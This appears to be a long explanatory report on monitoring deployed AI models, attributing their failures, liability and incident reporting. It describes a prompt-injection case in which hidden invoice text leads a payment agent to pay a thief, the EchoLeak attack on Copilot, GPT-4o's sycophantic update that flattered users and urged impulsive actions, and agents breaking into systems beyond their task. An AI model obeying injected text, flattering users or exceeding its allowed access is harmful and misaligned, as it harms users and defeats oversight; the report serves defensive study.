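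To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the rule keeps a running score. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the score. A correct case is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one changes the score by ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. The score never goes below zero, and the rule raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, here 5.

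It takes about 34 correct cases to cancel out one error. At an error rate of 2%, errors come about 50 cases apart, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one. At 4% they come about 25 cases apart, and the score climbs. Its average gain per case is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079,

so reaching 5 takes about 5/0.0079 ≈ 630 labelled cases after the change. (The true average is somewhat lower because the score cannot go below zero.) At 100 labels a day, that is six days plus the time it takes to get the labels. If a hospital's outcomes take two months to arrive, the total delay is about 66 days, and a faster statistical rule would barely shorten it.

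The alarm level controls how often the rule raises a false alarm. With the level at 5 and a steady error rate of 2%, the rule raises a false alarm roughly once in 28,000 cases, or every nine months. Raising the level to 7 delays detection by about two and a half days but reduces false alarms to about one every six years. The higher level suits most operators, though perhaps not those whose systems' errors can kill people.

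Because the score resets at zero, a long good record does not delay the alarm. The reset also makes a false alarm certain eventually, however high the alarm level is set.

### Tests that are valid at any time

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The idea comes from gambling. Suppose a bettor doubts that the model's error rate is only 2%. She starts with £1 and bets on every labelled case, fixing each bet before the answer is known. An error doubles her money, and a correct case multiplies it by 0.98 (more exactly, 0.96/0.98). At an error rate of exactly 2%, the game is fair, since

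0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

In a fair game, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she could stop at £20 and finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, by Ville's inequality, a bettor in a fair game who cannot go into debt has a probability of at most *a* of ever multiplying her starting money by 1/*a*. A hospital can therefore check her money after every case and raise an alarm at £20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

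Her bets are equivalent to the CUSUM steps, because doubling her money adds 0.693 to its logarithm, but her total is never reset. If the error rate is 4% from the start, she needs about 380 cases to reach £20. If it rises to 4% only after 1,000 cases at the normal rate, she typically has about a fifth of a penny left by then and needs about 1,180 more cases. One remedy is to divide the starting pound among bettors who begin on different dates. Practical versions also adjust the size of the bet based on past cases, and the game stays fair as long as each bet uses only past cases.

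CUSUM probably suits a hospital with enough staff to look into an occasional false alarm. The betting test is better suited to decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as withdrawing a product.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared such tests on scores that a language model gave to chatbot answers. Repeating a standard test on a rolling window at the 5% level, which is the usual practice, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Of its 60 apparent detections of a real change, 16 came before the change. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, stayed within its limit on false alarms but detected a small real change only 8% of the time, and setting it up required extra data from a period without drift.

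Anytime-valid tests can also be slow. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents one that checks whether a model's probabilities remain calibrated. It detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the input range.

### Experiments on harmful shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents an anytime-valid test for a harmful rise in errors, rather than for any change in the data. The test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. It requires some labels, but they can arrive late.

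*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. These predictions were poor, but they only had to separate the likely errors from the rest. The researchers trained models on data with certain groups mostly missing, then gradually brought those groups back. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

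The method did less well on real differences between places and years. The researchers trained income models on 2014 census data from one US state at a time and ran them on the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that quality has held up, because the method missed about half of the harmful shifts. Its guarantee also holds only if cases that look error-prone but are actually fine do not become more common, which nobody can check without labels. Because the second model uses only the inputs, it cannot detect concept drift that leaves them unchanged.

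In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined a few true labels with many machine-made ones and corrected the bias as in the example of the 1,500 cases. They had 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step.

| Test | Errors pass the limit | Alarm, combined labels | Alarm, true labels only |
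|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, growing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

In the image test, a method without any true labels raised no alarm. The machine-made labels shortened the delay by 20% in that test and by 12% in the other, a useful but modest improvement. Using GPT-4.1, a more capable labelling model, brought the language-model alarm forward to about step 450. The default limit on the chance of a false alarm was a fairly generous 25%, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

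Both later methods, like the original test, define harm by average performance since deployment, so they are slow to detect a decline in a system with a long good record. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate for 300 days and then a 4% rate. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average does not pass 3% for another 300 days, even if every case has a label. An operator could restart the average every few months, but would then have to divide the allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

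### When there is no single right answer

All these methods need errors that someone can count. An email draft or a piece of advice can be good in many ways, so providers often have a language model score the answers and track the average. But the judge model's own provider may update it without notice, so a falling average can mean either that the answers got worse or that the judge became stricter.

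Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores items from this set at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these new scores, so if they drift from the human scores, the judge must have changed. Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main quality score, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

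Li's experiments also show that averages can hide a decline in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected such a decline, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the answers, but one that tested each topic separately did.

An anchor set can show that a judge's scoring has changed, but a judge that scores consistently can still reward the wrong thing. Human ratings can also reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

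### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

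The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. The company had also run an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. None of the release checks measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the metrics instead.

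The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test measured the result with the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will do well in such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the release. But testers had noticed something before the release, so a rule about how much weight to give their impressions would have helped more than better statistics.

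### Three faults in Claude

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate faults made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that ran the models, and the models themselves had not changed.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
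| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

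Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Detecting the routing fault therefore took about three weeks or more, and Anthropic fixed it 30 days after it began. Anthropic stopped the corrupted output after eight days. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gave the dates of two of the faults.

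Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test, and the routing fault halves that rate for 0.8% of requests. The overall rate falls by only 0.32 percentage points. Anthropic would need about 97,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. In the worst hour, about 240 tasks would have been enough, but only if the test requests had gone through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

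Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search too. They restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The company also had no good way to link complaints to its own recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the server change, nobody immediately connected the two.

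Much the same thing happened in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default, deliberately trading some quality for speed, and reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. On 16 April the company added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model worse at programming, and removed it four days later. Once again, neither the company's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction about shorter answers, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs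 possible.

### How often people notice first

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found a similar pattern at Microsoft. They analysed the company's records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. (An incident here is any service failure, including an outage, whether or not it harmed anyone.)

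| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (company's own unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

For generative AI, the monitors missed more and were also wrong more often than people were. One likely reason is that the services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors measure failed requests, slow responses and the like, so they can miss a bad answer that arrives on time and without an error message. Of the severe incidents the researchers studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output of this kind, and the reports often came from users.

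The figures come from one company and end in early 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since then. They also exclude failures that nobody noticed. If people miss subtle declines in quality as often as monitors do, the true share of failures that monitors miss is well above 38.3%.

### Studying usage without reading conversations

Providers can learn a lot from conversations without having employees read them. For example, a program can count how many answers to English questions contain Thai characters and report only the total. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process after the 2025 faults, and the same check would work on live traffic.

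Complaints are more informative when a provider divides them by software version and server. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 3% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.016%, which nobody would notice. But when the provider divides the same complaints by server type, one group has three times the rate of the other. This only requires the system to record which server handled each request.

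Analysts sometimes need to know what conversations were about. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarize conversations without personal details and then groups similar ones. Analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. These can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a growing group of users who complain that the chatbot agrees with everything. The minimum size protects privacy, but it also hides rare failures.

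A provider could also have a language model answer a fixed question about each conversation in a random sample, such as whether the chatbot praised a plan with an obvious flaw. A CUSUM rule can then track the daily share of yes answers, and the provider can use an anchor set to check that the language model hasn't changed. This would have given OpenAI the measure of flattery it lacked in April 2025, but only if someone had thought to ask the question beforehand.

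Some harms don't appear in a provider's data. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, and the chatbot gradually becomes less fair to one group, the employer's conversations with it may look normal. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when effects are spread out like this, detecting them can depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

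## Tracing a failure to its cause and to whoever is responsible

When an AI system fails, people tend to ask whose fault it was, which combines three questions: which component failed, which organization could have prevented the failure, and who must pay for the harm. Engineers need to know which component failed before they can repair the system. Regulators usually care more about who could have prevented the failure, and victims about who pays.

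### One payment, three answers

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A software company built the agent on another provider's language model. The wholesaler's finance manager has set the agent to pay anything under £20,000 without approval. An employee tells it to pay the week's invoices. One invoice comes from a thief, who has copied a real supplier's layout and added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to use a new bank account. The agent pays the thief £18,000.

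The model failed because it treated text in a document as an instruction from its user. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and the model's provider probably could not have ruled it out, since no current training method makes a model immune to it. The software company could have prevented the loss with a few lines of ordinary code that compared each account number with the one on file. Yet the wholesaler will probably bear the loss, because it still owes the real supplier £18,000 and software contracts often cap the seller's liability.

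The answers can also change independently. If the software company had supplied the account check and the wholesaler had switched it off, the model would still be the component that failed, but preventing the loss would have been easiest for the wholesaler. If the bank had to refund victims of fraud, only the answer about payment would change.

### What the records must contain

Investigators can identify the failed component only if the system kept the right records.

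| Record | What it would settle about the payment |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, application, instructions and settings | Whether anyone had changed something shortly before |
| Inputs, including the original invoice file | Whether the new account number came from the employee or the hidden text |
| Context, meaning everything else the model received | Whether the model also had the supplier's old account number |
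| Tool calls and their results | What the agent sent to the bank, and whether the bank returned a warning |
| Permissions in force at the time | Who had allowed payments without approval |
| Human approvals, with what the person saw | Whether anyone had seen the new number and accepted it |
| Protected timestamps | The order of events, and whether anyone altered the log afterwards |

A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing one entry then changes every later hash. The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. The software company, the model provider and the bank also need a shared identifier for each request. Without one, investigators have to match entries by time, and a clock that is a minute wrong can make the payment appear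 to come before the invoice.

Good records let investigators rerun the failure. If the agent pays the thief in 60 of 100 reruns, in 55 with a newer model, and in none with the account check added, the missing check looks like the thing to fix. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, uses replays that change the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that developers don't train a model to work around a broken tool. But replays require the old model, which its provider may have retired.

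Sidhu and colleagues want organizations to preserve records of design changes, safeguards and approvals as well as logs of the agent's actions. The logs alone would not show, for example, that an engineer had proposed the account check in March and a manager had postponed it. The additional records matter most for deciding who could have prevented a failure.

### Event recorders and the AI Act's logs

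Cars have long had event data recorders to help establish what caused a crash and who was responsible. The recorder keeps overwriting a few seconds of data until a crash triggers it to save them. New cars sold in the EU must have one. The EU AI Act creates a looser equivalent for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for loans or jobs. These systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12), and both the provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must keep the logs.

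| | Vehicle event data recorder | Logs under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves data | In a crash | Throughout the system's use |
| Content | A fixed list, including speed, braking, seat belts and airbags | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with a fixed list only for remote biometric identification |
| Storage | In the car, locked after a crash that sets off the airbags | With the provider and the deployer, each for the logs it controls, for at least six months |
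| Protection | The data must survive the crash and resist tampering | These three articles set no such requirement |

The recorder's main advantage is its fixed list, which lets investigators compare crashes across manufacturers. But they can't tell from a few seconds of speed and braking data why driving software overlooked a pedestrian. For that they need sensor recordings and software versions, which are closer to what the AI Act's logs could contain. AI agents probably need both a continuous log and a minimum list of what every provider must record.

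The AI Act's logging duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover only high-risk systems, which probably do not include an agent that pays invoices. Even when a system is high-risk, the company that hosts the underlying model may not count as the system's provider, so Article 19 may not cover the host's logs.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

Aviation investigators trace a chain of causes from an airline's practices to a pilot's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach and sorts causes into three groups.

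System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the way its developers trained it, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. (The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.)

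In the invoice case, the system factor was that the scaffolding passed the invoice to the model without separating it from the employee's request. The hidden text and the generous payment limit were contextual factors. The model made an error of understanding when it took the hidden text for an instruction. If it had also received the old account number and ignored it, that would have been an error of observation. Each finding suggests a different repair, often by a different company.

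System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors also require different evidence. Change logs and records from the scaffolding help identify system factors, while user requests, web pages and details of the tools help identify contextual ones. The agent's actions and written reasoning bear on all three and are the main evidence of cognitive errors. The written reasoning is not fully reliable, though, because it doesn't always match what produced the model's answer.

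Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. Public information shows that Copilot's filters did not stop the attack, but not whether Copilot failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or recognized them and complied anyway. Investigators would need to see Copilot's reasoning to find out, and they would need the change logs to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

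Companies often delete such evidence quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Thirty days is short, given that the routing fault in Claude that year lasted 30 days before Anthropic fixed it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can do more harm, for example when it can access a user's accounts.

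### Automating the search for the decisive error

Even complete logs take a long time to read, especially when several agents work together, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake that caused a failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark that most later work uses, Who&When. It defines a decisive error with a thought experiment. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. If *Z* changes from 1 to 0, the error at step *t* was decisive. When several errors qualify, the benchmark counts the earliest:

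*t*\* = min {*t* : correcting step *t* changes *Z* from 1 to 0}.

In one of its cases, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. An agent retrieved one ranking correctly at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* while comparing the two rankings. As a result, the answer at step 19 was five instead of six.

The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

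Missing records explain part of this. Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably traced from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with full records. The best method that only read the logs found the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, and rose to 33% when they let the method rerun parts of the failed task.

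Newer models also do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models to find the error in Who&When's logs. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the correct step in 52% of the short logs, which average 9 steps. Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, which average 29 steps, with 39%. That is 11 of 28 logs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 59%.

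Other methods reconstruct how information passed between the agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at selected handovers whether an agent introduced a mistake or merely repeated one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple statistical model on the words in each step and uses no language model. All three papers test their methods on both natural failures and failures that researchers created by planting an error.

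| Share of decisive steps found | Natural failures | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 53% | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | 47% | 81% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27% | 91% |

(Duan and colleagues' natural failures are the ones with full records, while the other two groups used Who&When's. Guo and colleagues' figure for planted errors is for the largest of their three sets.)

The results on planted errors are weak evidence about real investigations. A planted error is often the only serious mistake in a run, while natural failures tend to contain several. In Guo and colleagues' planted set, a decision that their method found had introduced a mistake was the decisive error 60% of the time, compared with only 12% in natural failures. They also found that in 636 of 811 planted runs, a leftover field in the log contained the error's location. They removed the field, but a careless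 evaluation could reward a method for reading it.

A perfect score may not be meaningful, because experts often disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper argues that poor scores reflect the demand for a single answer more than weakness in the models. Disagreement limits how high scores can go, but it doesn't fully explain the poor ones, because better methods have raised step accuracy on the same Who&When labels from 14% to 53%.

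Benchmarks also differ in how they assign fault. Suppose one agent reads the thief's account number and a second agent, which is supposed to check it, fails to. Who&When would attribute the failure to the first agent, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the second, because the payment could still have been stopped until the check failed. An engineer could reasonably fix both agents.

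These tools are accurate enough to show an engineer where to start reading a log. In Deng and colleagues' best result, the tool comes within three steps of the decisive error in 72% of Who&When's failures, but it identifies the wrong agent in 28% of them. If different companies ran those agents, it would identify the wrong company just as often. Blaming whichever agent gave the final answer can be even less accurate. In one set of long logs in *CoLFA* (2026), a different agent had made the decisive error in 65% of the cases where that error was a decision.

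### Identifying an agent from outside

All these methods assume that someone has the logs. An outside victim often doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. Suppose a badly configured price-comparison agent floods a small web shop with requests until the site goes down. The shop can see the requests and the network addresses they came from, but cloud services and shared networks often hide who is behind an address. The model's provider knows which customer was running the agent, but not that the shop's site is down. Hugging Face was in a similar position to the shop in July 2026, when nothing in the attack traffic identified the intruder as OpenAI's agent.

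An agent identifier is a code that an agent presents when it deals with others. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The code has to identify one running agent, or instance, because many agents can share a model version, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. Knowing the version therefore only narrows the search. With a unique identifier, the shop could establish that all the requests came from one instance and find out where to send a complaint, but it would still not know why the agent misbehaved or who was at fault.

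Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If an agent shows every website the same code, the sites can combine their records and learn that one person has been looking for a divorce lawyer and a cancer clinic. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. One remedy is to give each site a different code and let only a trusted body link the codes to a person, on proof of harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) treats who can access an identifier and how far others can verify it as separate design choices. Criminals can still run agents without identifiers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers it too early to say whether such schemes will work at scale.

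*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without a permanent identifier. An authorized investigator places a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the string to its model, and the model's provider searches its logs from a narrow time window for that string. The last six characters allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so a chance match is very unlikely. If the agent's owner filters out such strings, the investigator can instead use an unusual combination of topic and style that the agent needs to do its task.

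This method reveals nobody's identity until someone complains. But it works only while the agent is active and reading what the investigator writes, and only if a provider hosts the model and keeps logs. The investigator may also have to ask several providers. Still, it seems a better first step than universal identifiers, because it depends on a few large providers rather than on every person who runs an agent.

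### Who has to pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. The law now expressly counts software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. It exempts free open-source software developed outside a business.

Suppose an agent that controls a family's heating turns off the boiler during a frost, and a burst pipe floods their flat. The family must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have the logs, but once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose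 that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If the underlying model was defective, the family can also sue the model's provider as the maker of a component. Each liable company owes the family the full amount, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves.

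Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep checking software after release.

However, the AI Act requires companies to keep logs for a minimum of six months, while people can usually bring a claim up to ten years after a product reached the market. By the time someone claims, the company may have lawfully deleted the relevant logs and have nothing to disclose. The rule on excessive difficulty may still help the claimant, but how much will depend on the courts.

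The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of private data. It also does not cover discrimination, or a hospital that uses a sound model carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects must therefore rely on existing discrimination and data protection law and on national rules about fault.

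The main computer-crime law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof in break-in cases that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Prosecutors can apply it to a person who tells an agent to break into a company. It is harder to apply when an engineer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks in to complete it, because the engineer did not intend the access and the agent is not a person who can be charged. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no party is clearly responsible when AI systems act by themselves.

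Criminal liability for a break-in by an AI agent generally depends on intent, but a victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in, for example by showing that the developer tested a capable hacking agent behind weak barriers. California has also barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove carelessness, and the developer holds much of the evidence.

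### Investigating without blame

People who expect a lawsuit write less down and say less to investigators. Aviation therefore separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, though lawyers can use facts its investigators gathered. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides for similar no-blame investigations of incidents involving self-driving vehicles.

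METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned repair would remove the cause. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff. Companies are unlikely to offer such access freely if every finding could become evidence against them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends trying "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and candid reporting, along with compulsory investigations of serious incidents and rules on which data developers must preserve.

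A safe harbour risks becoming an immunity. Aviation combines its protections with licences, compulsory recorders and regulators who can ground an aircraft, while AI companies face much less oversight of this kind. If they got the protections without the duties, victims could lose evidence and careless companies would have less to fear.

A sensible compromise would protect what people say to investigators but keep the logs available to courts and regulators. Companies that hide an incident or ignore a known fault would not get this protection. Compensation should also depend as little as possible on blame. In Great Britain, when a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer generally pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to wait to find out whether the camera, the software or a missed update was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

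## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

People outside a company can investigate its system's failure only if they know about it, so several laws require companies to report certain incidents within a fixed time. The laws differ most on whether companies must report dangerous failures that hurt nobody.

### The main rules

The table covers the EU and the United States. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. The European Commission's AI Office regulates such models.

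| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
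| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
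| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |
| US road regulator's standing order | Makers and operators that NHTSA names | Crash during automated driving or within 30 seconds of it | 5 days if severe, otherwise monthly | NHTSA | Crash data, partly redacted |
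| US medical device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury that a device may have helped cause; for manufacturers, also some malfunctions | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA; hospitals send most injury reports to the manufacturer | Searchable database |

These deadlines generally run from when a company learns of the incident, which favours companies with poor monitoring. A company that takes three weeks to notice that its system has injured someone can report it about five weeks after the event and still meet a 15-day deadline. Regulators could discourage slow detection by requiring each report to state when the failure began, then comparing how long different companies take to detect failures.

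Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls in Lyon puts a man with a heart attack last in the queue, and he dies. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk. Under *Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must report the incident to the French authority as soon as it suspects that the ranking contributed to the death. The report is due no later than ten days after the provider or, where applicable, the ambulance service becomes aware of the incident.

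The provider can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. The French authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. The provider would have had nothing to report if a dispatcher had noticed the mistake and sent an ambulance in time.

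If a sepsis model counts as a medical device, its provider reports deaths and injuries under EU medical device law, and only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act. A company that makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that involves. Companies that decline to sign the code must show that they comply in some other way. Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*,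 a summary by the law firm BCLP. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025).

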